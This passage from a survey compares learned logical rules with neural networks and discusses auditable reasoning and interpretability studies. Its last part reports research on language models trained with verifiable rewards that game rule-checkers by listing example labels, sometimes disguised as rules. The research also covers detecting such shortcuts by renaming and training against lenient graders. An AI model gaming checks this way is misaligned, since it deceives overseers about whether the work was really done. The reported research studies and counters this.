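A rule learner needs few examples when the right rule is in its search space and the examples are accurate. The reason is a simple calculation. Suppose a candidate rule gives the wrong answer in more than 5% of cases. The chance that it fits n random examples is then less than 0.95ⁿ. With N candidates, the chance that any such rule fits all the examples is less than:

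$$N \times 0.95^{\,n}$$

For the 27 million rule bodies in the second row of the earlier table, 400 examples bring this down to about 3%. For the 22 billion in the last row, about 530 examples are enough. The second space is more than 800 times as large, and an exhaustive search would need proportionally more tests, but only a third more data. A broader language bias therefore mainly increases computation. A neural network can also learn from few examples, but it has no comparably short list of candidates from which to derive such a bound.

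The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the examples, so it doesn't explain the results on SCAN, where MetaInduce trained on short commands and succeeded on long ones. It succeeded there because of the form of its rules, since "[A] twice" applies to a phrase of any length. Neural networks can also acquire some of this ability. Lake and Baroni, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network on a constantly changing series of tasks that require combining known parts in new ways, and it generalized about as systematically as people. The network could then learn new words from a few examples, but only after training on many other tasks.

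Learning rules clearly takes less data than training a network from scratch when the task has a regular structure. Rules have no clear advantage over a language model pretrained on much of the internet in the number of new examples required, except perhaps on problems unlike anything in the model's training data. The pretrained models in ALBI solved all 30 of Popper's tasks from the same examples, though they took 4 to 20 times as long on average.

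### When do rules lose accuracy?

Rules lose accuracy when the right answer depends on adding up weak evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease whenever a patient has at least five of ten symptoms. A network can represent this with ten equal weights and a threshold. Representing it with one-step rules takes 252 of them, one for each combination of five symptoms. A learner might find a few of the most common combinations and miss the rest. It could instead invent relations for counting, but that requires a much larger search.

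Exceptions also cause losses, because a rule that can only add conclusions has to be either too broad or too narrow, as with *vamos*. Forcing a network to match such rules exactly has the same effect, which is why the monotonic networks described earlier lost up to 22 percentage points on data with exceptions. Some ILP systems do learn rules with "not" in their premises, but the proof that Shrinker never removes the best hypothesis doesn't cover such rules, so part of the recent speedup may be unavailable for tasks that need exceptions.

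How much lost accuracy matters depends on the kind of error. MetaInduce's Spanish rules were too narrow and often gave no answer, but the answers they gave were usually right. A user could accept those and pass the remaining words to a neural network. *HyDI* (2026) combines the rule learner Popper with deep learning to classify chemicals in the ChEBI database. In such a combination, only the answers that follow from the rules come with a checkable proof. The cases left to the network are likely to be the irregular ones, which a person would have the most reason to check.

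## Why is auditable reasoning argued to matter, and does it help the people who read it?

Learned rules can be less accurate than a neural network, so the case for them depends on other benefits. Auditable reasoning leaves a record that others can inspect, and its advocates usually give one or more of four arguments for it. The first is that a checker lets users rely on an answer without trusting the program that produced it. The second is that errors are easier to trace and fix in an explicit rule than in a set of weights. The third is that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read, and the fourth is that people affected by a decision need reasons they can dispute. Only the first argument works without a human reader. The others assume that people who see the reasoning will understand it and notice its mistakes, and experiments have only partly confirmed this assumption.

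### Relying on an answer without trusting the program

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) recommend that programs return a "witness" with every answer, which a much simpler program can check. Programs have bugs, and no number of successful tests guarantees that the next answer will be right. Proving a whole program correct would help, but it is often too much work, and users mostly need the particular answer they are given to be right.

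Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1001 and 728 is 91. Anyone can confirm that 91 divides both numbers, but there might be a larger common divisor. A certifying program also returns the numbers 3 and −4, because:

$$3 \times 1001 - 4 \times 728 = 91$$

Any number that divides both 1001 and 728 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 91 and can't be larger. The program may be wrong about other pairs, but it is right about this one, and the user doesn't need to know how it found the answer.

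Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher knew the problem from their own software library, LEDA. An early version of its test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly rejected a graph that can be. A certifying version returns either a layout without crossings or, if none exists, a part of the graph that makes one impossible.

A rule learner's witness is the proof, which shows only that the answer follows from the rules. Someone who asks whether Ann is Carl's grandparent also needs the rule to be right, whereas the divisor program's witness establishes exactly what its user wants to know.

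Negative answers need a witness too. When MetaInduce reports that a statement has no proof, the user has to trust that its search missed nothing. In Datalog, a program could instead return a list of statements that includes all the facts and to which the rules add nothing new. For the family in the first section, this list has three entries:

```
parent(ann, bob)     parent(bob, carl)     grandparent(ann, carl)
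```

The grandparent rule yields only facts already listed here, so grandparent(bob, ann) can't follow. For the medical ontology that Tantow and colleagues used, the list would have more than 1.8 million entries, so checking it would take far more work than checking a short proof. This matters in practice, since an organization may refuse an application simply because no rule grants it.

### Finding and repairing the faulty rule

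In the fall of 2026, Thore Graepel, who helped build the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, argued more broadly for auditable reasoning in *MIT Technology Review*. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, gives its title as, roughly, "Don't be fooled: LLMs can't reason." Graepel argues that in medicine, engineering and science, how a system reached a conclusion is as important as the conclusion. After a wrong diagnosis, people need to find out whether the cause was faulty inference, invalid evidence or a false assumption.

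According to Graepel, language models don't make this possible because they have no explicit record of candidate hypotheses or the confidence assigned to each. Graepel also says that their knowledge and reasoning are mixed together in the same weights, and that their chains of thought are often stories made up afterward. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is similarly skeptical of chains of thought and calls them "mumblings."

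With explicit rules, locating an error can be a routine procedure. Suppose a bank's system refuses Ann a loan, and a loan officer is sure that this is wrong. The proof used two facts and two rules:

```
fact 1    late_payment(ann)
fact 2    no_guarantor(ann)
rule 1    high_risk(X) :- late_payment(X)
rule 2    refuse(X)    :- high_risk(X), no_guarantor(X)
```

The officer first checks the premises of the last step. Ann has no guarantor, but the officer judges that she is not a high risk. The officer then checks the premise of the earlier step, which led to the conclusion that she was. If Ann did pay late, rule 1 is wrong, because it led from a true premise to a false conclusion. If she didn't, fact 1 is wrong.

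Ehud Shapiro developed a procedure of this kind for debugging logic programs in the early 1980s. If the person answers each question correctly, it always ends at a false fact or a faulty rule. In a chain of 1,000 steps, each depending only on the one before, the person can check the middle statement, discard half the chain and repeat, finding the error in about ten questions.

Repairing the rule is harder than finding it. Deleting rule 1 would also undo correct refusals, and a narrower version might have its own faults. But the bank can apply the new rules to all its past cases and see which decisions change and why. If it used a neural network instead, it could retrain the network and compare decisions, but it couldn't trace each change to a particular rule.

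A well-known case from medicine shows the benefit of readable rules. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a 1990s project that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate model, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A rule learner trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was in the data because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and might have learned others they could not see, so they chose the simpler model. Reading the rule revealed the fault only because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for these patients.

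Graepel's model for an auditable system is AlphaGo. Its most famous move, Move 37 in a game against Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a mistake to experts. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it because its search of possible continuations found that the move led to a good position. The search tree recorded every continuation considered. Graepel wants general reasoning systems to keep a comparable record of what they have established, doubted and ruled out, with a separate judge that would accept a new claim only if the evidence supported it.

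This record would be less open than a proof from rules. An auditor of AlphaGo's search tree can see which position AlphaGo was playing toward, but the reason for preferring that position is a neural network's estimate. Graepel also suggests that language models could help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. If they do, people could inspect every entry, but no program could check the entries against fixed rules.

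David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto objected that people fail Graepel's tests too, since nobody can inspect their beliefs directly and they invent explanations afterward. Graepel replied that people reason poorly on their own, better with pen and paper, and well only if they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud answered that language models with similar tools should then count as reasoning, and asked whether Graepel was planning to build that.

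Duvenaud seems to have the stronger argument about whether language models can reason. In the weeks after the essay, language models used Lean to settle famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because an independent checker had verified it, not because they trusted the model's explanation of its reasoning. This supports Graepel's case for a separate judge, at least in fields where an exact one exists.

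Graepel also has a commercial interest in the argument. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and launched a company, Metis Reasoning, on October 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). The company's white paper lists hallucination and reasoning that nobody can audit among the significant problems "that no amount of scaling can solve." In a discussion of the essay, a critic conceded that he would not yet let a language model decide his medical treatment. But he blamed current training methods and expected better ones to fix the problem, while Graepel thinks fixing it requires a different architecture.

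### Interpretable models for important decisions

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than explanations of models they can't. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation agrees in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is right in their case. Rules extracted from a network have the same problem unless they match the network in every case.

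Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

```
if       age 18 to 20 and male                      predict arrest
else if  age 21 to 23 and 2 or 3 prior offenses     predict arrest
else if  more than 3 prior offenses                 predict arrest
else                                                predict no arrest
```

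On data from a Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin points out that a typing error in one of them can change a score without anyone noticing. With the list, a defendant can check the result in seconds, and can also see that the first rule depends on sex and object to that.

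Rudin's argument depends on the claim that readable models are usually as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and prior offenses. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model for pneumonia risk that was at least as accurate as a complex one, so the pneumonia case does not contradict this claim. The claim is weaker for other kinds of data, such as the Turkish word forms on which MetaInduce did much worse than a network. Rudin allows for this by proposing only that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

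London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that accuracy should come first when no such model exists. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. Treatments with convincing explanations have also turned out to be useless or harmful. Medicine therefore relies on careful trials, and London thinks AI systems should meet the same standard.

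The asthma rule shows how demanding that standard has to be. Tests on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, because those hospitals gave patients with asthma intensive treatment. The only test that could have exposed the error was a trial in which the model's predictions influenced treatment, which would have put its patients at some risk. Reading the rule was faster and safer. London could reply that reading worked only because doctors happened to know the rule was wrong, and that it would not have revealed an error in a rule about an unfamiliar drug.

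Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that people use "interpretable" to mean different things: that a person could work through the whole model by hand, that each part has an understandable meaning, or that the model comes with a plausible explanation afterward. A model may have one of these properties without the others. Lipton notes that a very long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Each of the 1,467 rules that Amazon's software produced from a single policy document may be readable, but nobody can keep all of them in mind.

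The objection affects any claim that rules are easy for people to understand, which needs a measurable definition, but not the argument about checkers, because "valid" has an exact definition. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested two measurable definitions of understanding in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output for a given input, and then to say how the output would change if the input changed slightly. People were less accurate when a task required more arithmetic and comparisons. A rule's readability therefore depends partly on its length, even if it uses only plain words.

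Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further and argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified trust or the absence of discrimination, and that there may be better means. For example, an employer can find out whether a hiring model puts women at a disadvantage by comparing its decisions about similar men and women, without looking inside it.

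However, such a comparison can reveal problems only in the cases somebody tests. Rule extraction, for example, exposed the network rule "everything is a publication" after the usual tests had missed it. Interpretability was only a means to an end there too, but it was effective. Krishnan's argument is a good reason to compare the effort of reading rules with that of running more tests, and the better choice will probably vary between systems.

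### Reasons that people can contest

A system's average accuracy may help a hospital choose a model, but it doesn't tell a person who was refused a benefit whether that refusal was a mistake. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests. To plan ahead, they have to know which rules apply to them, and to correct an error, they have to know why a decision went against them.

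The European Union's AI Act includes two duties of this kind. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to operate transparently enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output. If an organization bases a decision on such a system's output, for example in lending or hiring, and the decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

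For uses such as lending and hiring, Articles 13 and 86 of the act were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The new date is December 2, 2027 for these uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, kept its original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them were also postponed, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

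Neither article requires a machine-checkable proof, and a proof alone might not satisfy a court. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an older right to information about automated decisions, under the General Data Protection Regulation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough as an explanation. It suggested that telling people how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

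A long derivation describes every step in detail, so the applicant needs a summary, which could leave out something important. Explicit rules at least allow a program to compute the kind of answer the court suggested. For example, given all the rules, it could work out which changes would reverse the decision for the family described earlier, who were refused public housing. The family's lawyer can also receive the proof and run it through a checker.

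### Can learned rules teach people?

Researchers in ILP often present readability as one of its main advantages. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* calls it a strong motivation for the approach. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) says the field treats a set of induced rules, possibly with a proof, as an explanation of the examples. In the 1980s, Donald Michie raised the separate question of whether people learn anything from such explanations.

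Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express in symbols what it has learned. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than if they had studied the data alone. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that later work focused on predictive accuracy because it is easy to measure, which favored statistical methods over symbolic ones.

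In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the third criterion with people. Participants could not work out a relation between objects from examples, but when they were then given a rule that Metagol had learned, they could apply it correctly. Rule learners can evidently help people learn some ideas that are hard to discover but easy to use.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues allow for the possibility that an explanation makes people worse. They define its effect as a difference:

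$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

Here C_ex is how well people do after seeing both examples and the learned rules, and C is how well they do after seeing only examples. For instance, if people average 60% with examples alone and 50% with the rules added, the effect is −10 percentage points and the explanation is harmful.

Ai and Muggleton's group tested whether explanations help people play a simple two-player game. They had predicted that an explanation would help only if it was simple enough to learn and took less mental effort to apply than working out the move without it. People who received rules that met both conditions played significantly better than those who taught themselves. Rules that did not meet the conditions made people play significantly worse, even though the rules were correct.

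The order of lessons matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that people understood some tasks better after learning a simpler one. Explaining the first task sometimes also helped people with the second. Some participants rediscovered "divide and conquer," the strategy of splitting a problem into smaller ones and combining the results.

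These experiments support the claim that learned rules can be understandable, at least when they are short and sensibly ordered. They provide little evidence about auditing. The participants had to apply correct rules, and being good at that may not make someone better at noticing when a rule is wrong, which is what an auditor has to do.

### Do readers notice mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct a model more often if they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a weight and adds up the results.

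In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 1,250 online workers in the United States into five groups of about 250. Four groups each saw a different version of the model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same eight features of each apartment, and the four versions gave the same rounded predictions. Any difference between these four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

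After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve more. For each one, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. Participants who could see the weights had an advantage in principle, because the weights showed how much the model added for each bathroom.

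People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they did understand it better. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. On the unusual apartments, people who could see the weights corrected the errors less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the design to find out why:

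| Experiment | Change from the first experiment | Correction of the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | worse with visible weights |
| 2 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | worse with visible weights |
| 3 | people made their own estimate before seeing the model | people with visible weights did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | some people saw a note that an apartment was unusual | worse with visible weights, but almost no difference with the note |

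The results suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. A later analysis of the first two experiments fits this explanation. The group that saw all eight weights had the most information, but it was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

The participants were not experts, and they received a flat payment of $2.50, so they had little reason to study the weights carefully. An engineer looking for a fault has more time and knows there is one to find. A linear formula also differs from a proof, in which each step has a stated reason. The study shows that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still miss its mistakes, but because of these differences it doesn't show that proofs make auditors worse.

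*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with written explanations. In an experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions, explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether these were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

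Explanations work better when they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In hard mazes, a highlighted path made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but people can quickly follow a marked path and see that it crosses a wall. The path serves the same purpose as a witness in McConnell and colleagues' work, with a person as the checker.

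The access-policy tool from Vatsa and colleagues fits this pattern, because reviewers no longer had to work out which requests a policy allowed. LeanSide's English versions of students' steps also made checking easier, but students sometimes overlooked a changed step that the system had marked as verified. A checker's approval may therefore make people less careful about the parts it did not check.

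For an auditable system, this evidence favors asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the proof, pointing out unusual cases, and showing what a rule implies for particular people as well as the rule itself. No study described here has tested whether people find faulty learned rules more often from reading machine-checkable proofs than from reading a language model's explanation.

### Proofs that nobody can read

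A proof that a machine can check may be far too long for a person to follow. The most extreme recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times, Levent Alpöge, who announced the proof, says a printed version would be too long for any human to check. At five seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, reading it once would take about 12 years. The most compressed version has 76,000 lines and would take less than three weeks at the same speed, but heavily compressed code is much harder to understand, so reading it would be slower.

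Some proofs are longer still. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied whether the whole numbers can be colored red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colors is enough to prove it. From 7,825 on, no coloring works, and the proof of this took up about 200 terabytes. A program checked the proof, but the proof gives a reader no idea why 7,825 is the limit.

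That may be enough for a mathematician who only wants to use a theorem, since the argument from certifying algorithms does not require a human reader. Such a proof gives little support to the other three arguments for auditable reasoning. Nobody can learn a method from it, and an applicant who received one with a refusal would not find a reason in it that they could contest.

Short proofs can be unreadable as well. A checker treats these two rules in the same way:

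```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)
p7(X, Z)          :- p3(X, Y), p3(Y, Z)
```

In another experiment, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that people had more trouble understanding logic programs whose relations had meaningless names. This is a particular problem for systems that invent their own relations, as differentiable ILP did for divisibility by 3, because somebody has to work out what each relation means and name it. A proof checker doesn't test whether the name fits. If a programmer calls a relation "parent" when it means "guardian," the proof is still valid, and a reader will probably trust it more than one that uses a meaningless name such as p3.

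Proofs from rule learners are usually much shorter than those in mathematics. Those from the logic puzzles were at most five steps deep, and a patient reader can follow them. Each proof uses only a few of the 79 rules that MetaInduce learned, so a reader can check whether one answer is justified by looking at those few. But to predict how the system will treat other cases, a reader has to read all 79, which average 36 symbols each.

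## Does a rule that fits every example capture the right pattern?

Reading a rule shows what it implies for new cases, but not whether the examples justify it. Several rules can fit the same examples but disagree about the next case, and a proof from any of them is equally valid. A language model can also fit the examples by listing their labels instead of finding a rule, and training against an automatic check can teach it to do this.

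### Four trains and a fifth

In a classic exercise for rule learners, some trains go east and others go west, and the learner has to work out why. Here is a tiny version in which each train has one car:

| Train | Color | Length | Wall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | long | full | east |
| 2 | red | long | railing | east |
| 3 | blue | short | full | west |
| 4 | green | short | railing | west |
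| 5 | red | short | full | ? |

All of these rules fit the first four trains:

```
r1   eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), color(C,red)
r2   eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), length(C,long)
r3   westbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), length(C,short)
```

A program can use r1 to prove that train 5 goes east, or r3 to prove that it goes west. A checker that has the corresponding rule accepts either proof, because the premises are true and the step is an instance of the rule. Neither proof shows that its rule is based on only four trains.

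If the only colors are red, blue and green, there are 12 possible kinds of train. The table labels four of them, and the other eight could each go east or west, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 ways to complete the table. Train 5 goes east in exactly half of these. So without some preference among rules, the examples provide no information about train 5.

Real data can be just as ambiguous. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of genetic observations that more than 100 hypotheses fit. It also tests whether language models can find all the hypotheses that fit a set of observations. The models' answers were often valid, but as the number of valid hypotheses grew, the models increasingly repeated the same few. Suppose there are 100 valid hypotheses, and on each attempt a model has a 99% chance of giving one of the same three. After 100 attempts, it will have found only about four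 on average. Repeatedly getting the same rule from a model is therefore weak evidence that no other rule fits.

### What does a preference for short rules justify?

Most rule learners prefer the shortest rule that fits. This doesn't help with train 5, because r1 and r2 are the same length. Length also depends on the vocabulary. If the background knowledge included a relation red_train(T), r1 would need only one premise, and the learner would choose it over r2.

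The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1955 with the invented word "grue." In the version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011), something is grue if it is green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterward, and "bleen" is the reverse. "All emeralds are green" is short in English, but someone whose language had only "grue" and "bleen" would need a much longer sentence. Aaronson replies that the choice of words matters less as problems get larger, because translating between two vocabularies usually adds little to a long description. But learned rules often have only two or three premises, so one extra premise matters a lot.

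Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that a preference for short rules can be justified as a means to reliable learning, without assuming that the truth is simple. Learning theory shows that success on the examples is a reliable sign of success on new cases only if the set of candidate rules is limited, because a large enough set contains some rule that fits any data by luck.

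The guarantee is that a learner with enough examples will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best candidate, but even the best candidate may be poor. Sterkenburg points out that this will probably be noticeable, because the rule the learner finds will also do badly on the examples.

### How many examples are enough?

The calculation in the section on costs started with a number of examples and gave the chance that a bad rule fits them all. Solving it for the number of examples m gives a standard bound:

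$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance of failure. If the right rule is among the candidates and the learner sees m independent random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all is wrong in at most a share ε of new cases. This table sets both ε and δ to 5%:

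| Candidates | Number | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of color, length and wall for the trains above | 36 | 132 |
| Rule bodies with up to four premises, from the earlier table | 27 million | 403 |
| Programs of three rules, with five templates and ten relations | 125 billion | 571 |
| Every way of labeling 1,024 kinds of train | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 |

The third row uses a formula from *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019), in which t templates and p relations allow at most (tp³)ⁿ programs of n rules. In the last row, the bound requires more examples than there are kinds of train, so a learner that treats every labeling as possible has to see nearly every kind.

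The bound limits how often rival rules can disagree, but it gives no guarantee with only four trains. With 132 random trains, r1 and r2 could both still fit, but each would probably be wrong about at most 5% of new trains, so they would disagree about at most 10%.

The bound also explains why short rules deserve some trust. There are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ strings of at most b bits, so there are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ rules that short. For a 20-bit rule that fits 400 examples, the bound on the error rate is 4.4%. For a 400-bit rule, with one bit per example, it is 70%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* also concludes that a hypothesis loses its predictive power as its length approaches that of the data. Many of Hypothesis Frontier's formulas that failed in unseen worlds were long relative to their data.

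Aaronson thinks the theory's most serious drawback is that it assumes later cases come from the same source as the examples. If a railway starts painting its westbound trains red, r1 could fail on the new trains, no matter how many old ones it fit.

### Listing the labels instead of finding a rule

Developers often use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models to reason. The model answers many questions, a program checks each answer, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. When the answer should be a rule, the simplest program is an extensional check, which tests only whether the answer labels the given examples correctly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that some models trained with RLVR pass such checks without giving a rule.

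The tasks came from SLR-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). For each task, a program creates a hidden rule, then generates trains and uses the rule to label them eastbound or westbound until it has enough of each. It then writes a prompt containing the facts and labels, and a separate Prolog program that can test any proposed answer. The prompt asks for the shortest rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. The benchmark has 20 levels with 50 test tasks each, and rules at the higher levels can involve arithmetic or recursion.

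Some models answered with a list, either openly or disguised as a rule:

```
a rule             eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
an open list       eastbound(train0).  eastbound(train1).  ...
a disguised list   eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1) ; has_car(T,car1_1) ; ...
```

The semicolon means "or." Each car belongs to one train, so naming a car identifies its train. Both lists yield every eastbound train and no westbound one, so an extensional check accepts them, but they don't help classify any other train.

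To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues tested every answer twice, the second time with all the trains and cars renamed but their colors and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of trains fails because it uses the old names. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original test and failed the renamed one. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights or reasoning.

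This table shows results for some of the models. "Solved" means the answer passed the renamed test, and the 250 hardest tasks are those from levels 16 to 20.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Solved, 250 hardest tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | presumably | 23% | 32 |
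| GPT-5-mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 |

As GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort rose, it solved more tasks but also produced more shortcuts. Shortcuts were also much more common on hard tasks. The models together produced 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, although GPT-5-nano alone produced almost three-quarters of them. The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at high effort, not 84.

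An extensional check, which tests only whether a rule fits the examples, would have ranked the models in the wrong order. On the 250 hardest tasks, it would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5-nano's answers, 68% of GPT-5-mini's at high effort, and 50% of GPT-5's.

The eight models that presumably had no RLVR training produced no shortcuts. This comparison can't establish that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained its models. RLVR also doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since two of the three OLMo models produced none. The most informative pair is OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training setup, but OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR. Of the two, only OLMo-3.1 produced shortcuts.

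To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the check that set the reward. They scored both copies on both checks, each out of 10 points. In the copy trained with the extensional check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the score on renamed tasks leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the copy trained on renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero.

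This is good evidence that an extensional check can cause the behavior and that a stricter one can prevent it. But it comes from one small model with one run per check, and all the tasks are about trains. The test also can't show whether a model intended to exploit the check.

### When does an imperfect check do harm?

A grader of explanations can have the same weakness as an extensional check. Arunkumar and colleagues used such a grader for access decisions like GlassGate's. It accepts any set of features that forces the decision, so citing all ten features always passes. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter gets a full score, but its true score is about 0.55. Training with this grader raised the score it gave to 0.940, while the true faithfulness of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the exact score set the reward instead, faithfulness rose to 0.838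 in one run and 0.905 in another.

Training with the generous grader gave results 0.218 points worse than training on the exact score in the original setup, but only 0.017 to 0.096 points worse in ten runs on other software. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a grader before training by giving it pairs of explanations whose true scores are known. The grader for sufficient reasons ranked the worse explanation higher in 21% of pairs. They also found that overly generous graders did more damage than overly strict ones that ranked explanations equally badly.

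A rising reward can hide the problem. Suppose a check accepts 60% of a model's answers, and a tenth of those are lists. Later it accepts 70%, and three-tenths of those are lists. The reward has gone up, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 49%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone can't reveal this, however long it is. The record contains only questions, answers and the check's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. The trainer needs separate information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted answers. In their experiments, adding such audits to training reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

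Some imperfect checks do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code, rewarding them for passing either a weak set of about 3 tests per task or a larger set of about 105. After 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks when trained with the weak set than with the larger one. About half of the programs that passed the weak set but failed the larger one were actually wrong, but such programs did not become more common during training.

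*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for the difference. In its experiments, the harm from wrongly accepted answers depended on whether they were easy to learn and conflicted with the right behavior. Listing labels is a single trick that works on every training task, whereas a wrong program passes only its own task's tests. The models in the code study were also smaller, so larger ones might learn to exploit the same tests.

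### Which remedies catch which mistakes?

Suppose the hidden rule for the trains at the start of this section is that trains with a red car go east. This table shows whether three remedies would expose four wrong answers, all of which fit the original four trains:

| Wrong answer: a train goes east if it is … | Rename the trains | Add a westbound train (blue, long, full) | Add an eastbound train (red, short, full) |
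|---|---|---|---|
| train 1 or train 2 | caught | missed | caught |
| red, long and full, or red, long and with a railing | missed | missed | caught |
| long | missed | caught | caught |
| red or long | missed | caught | missed |

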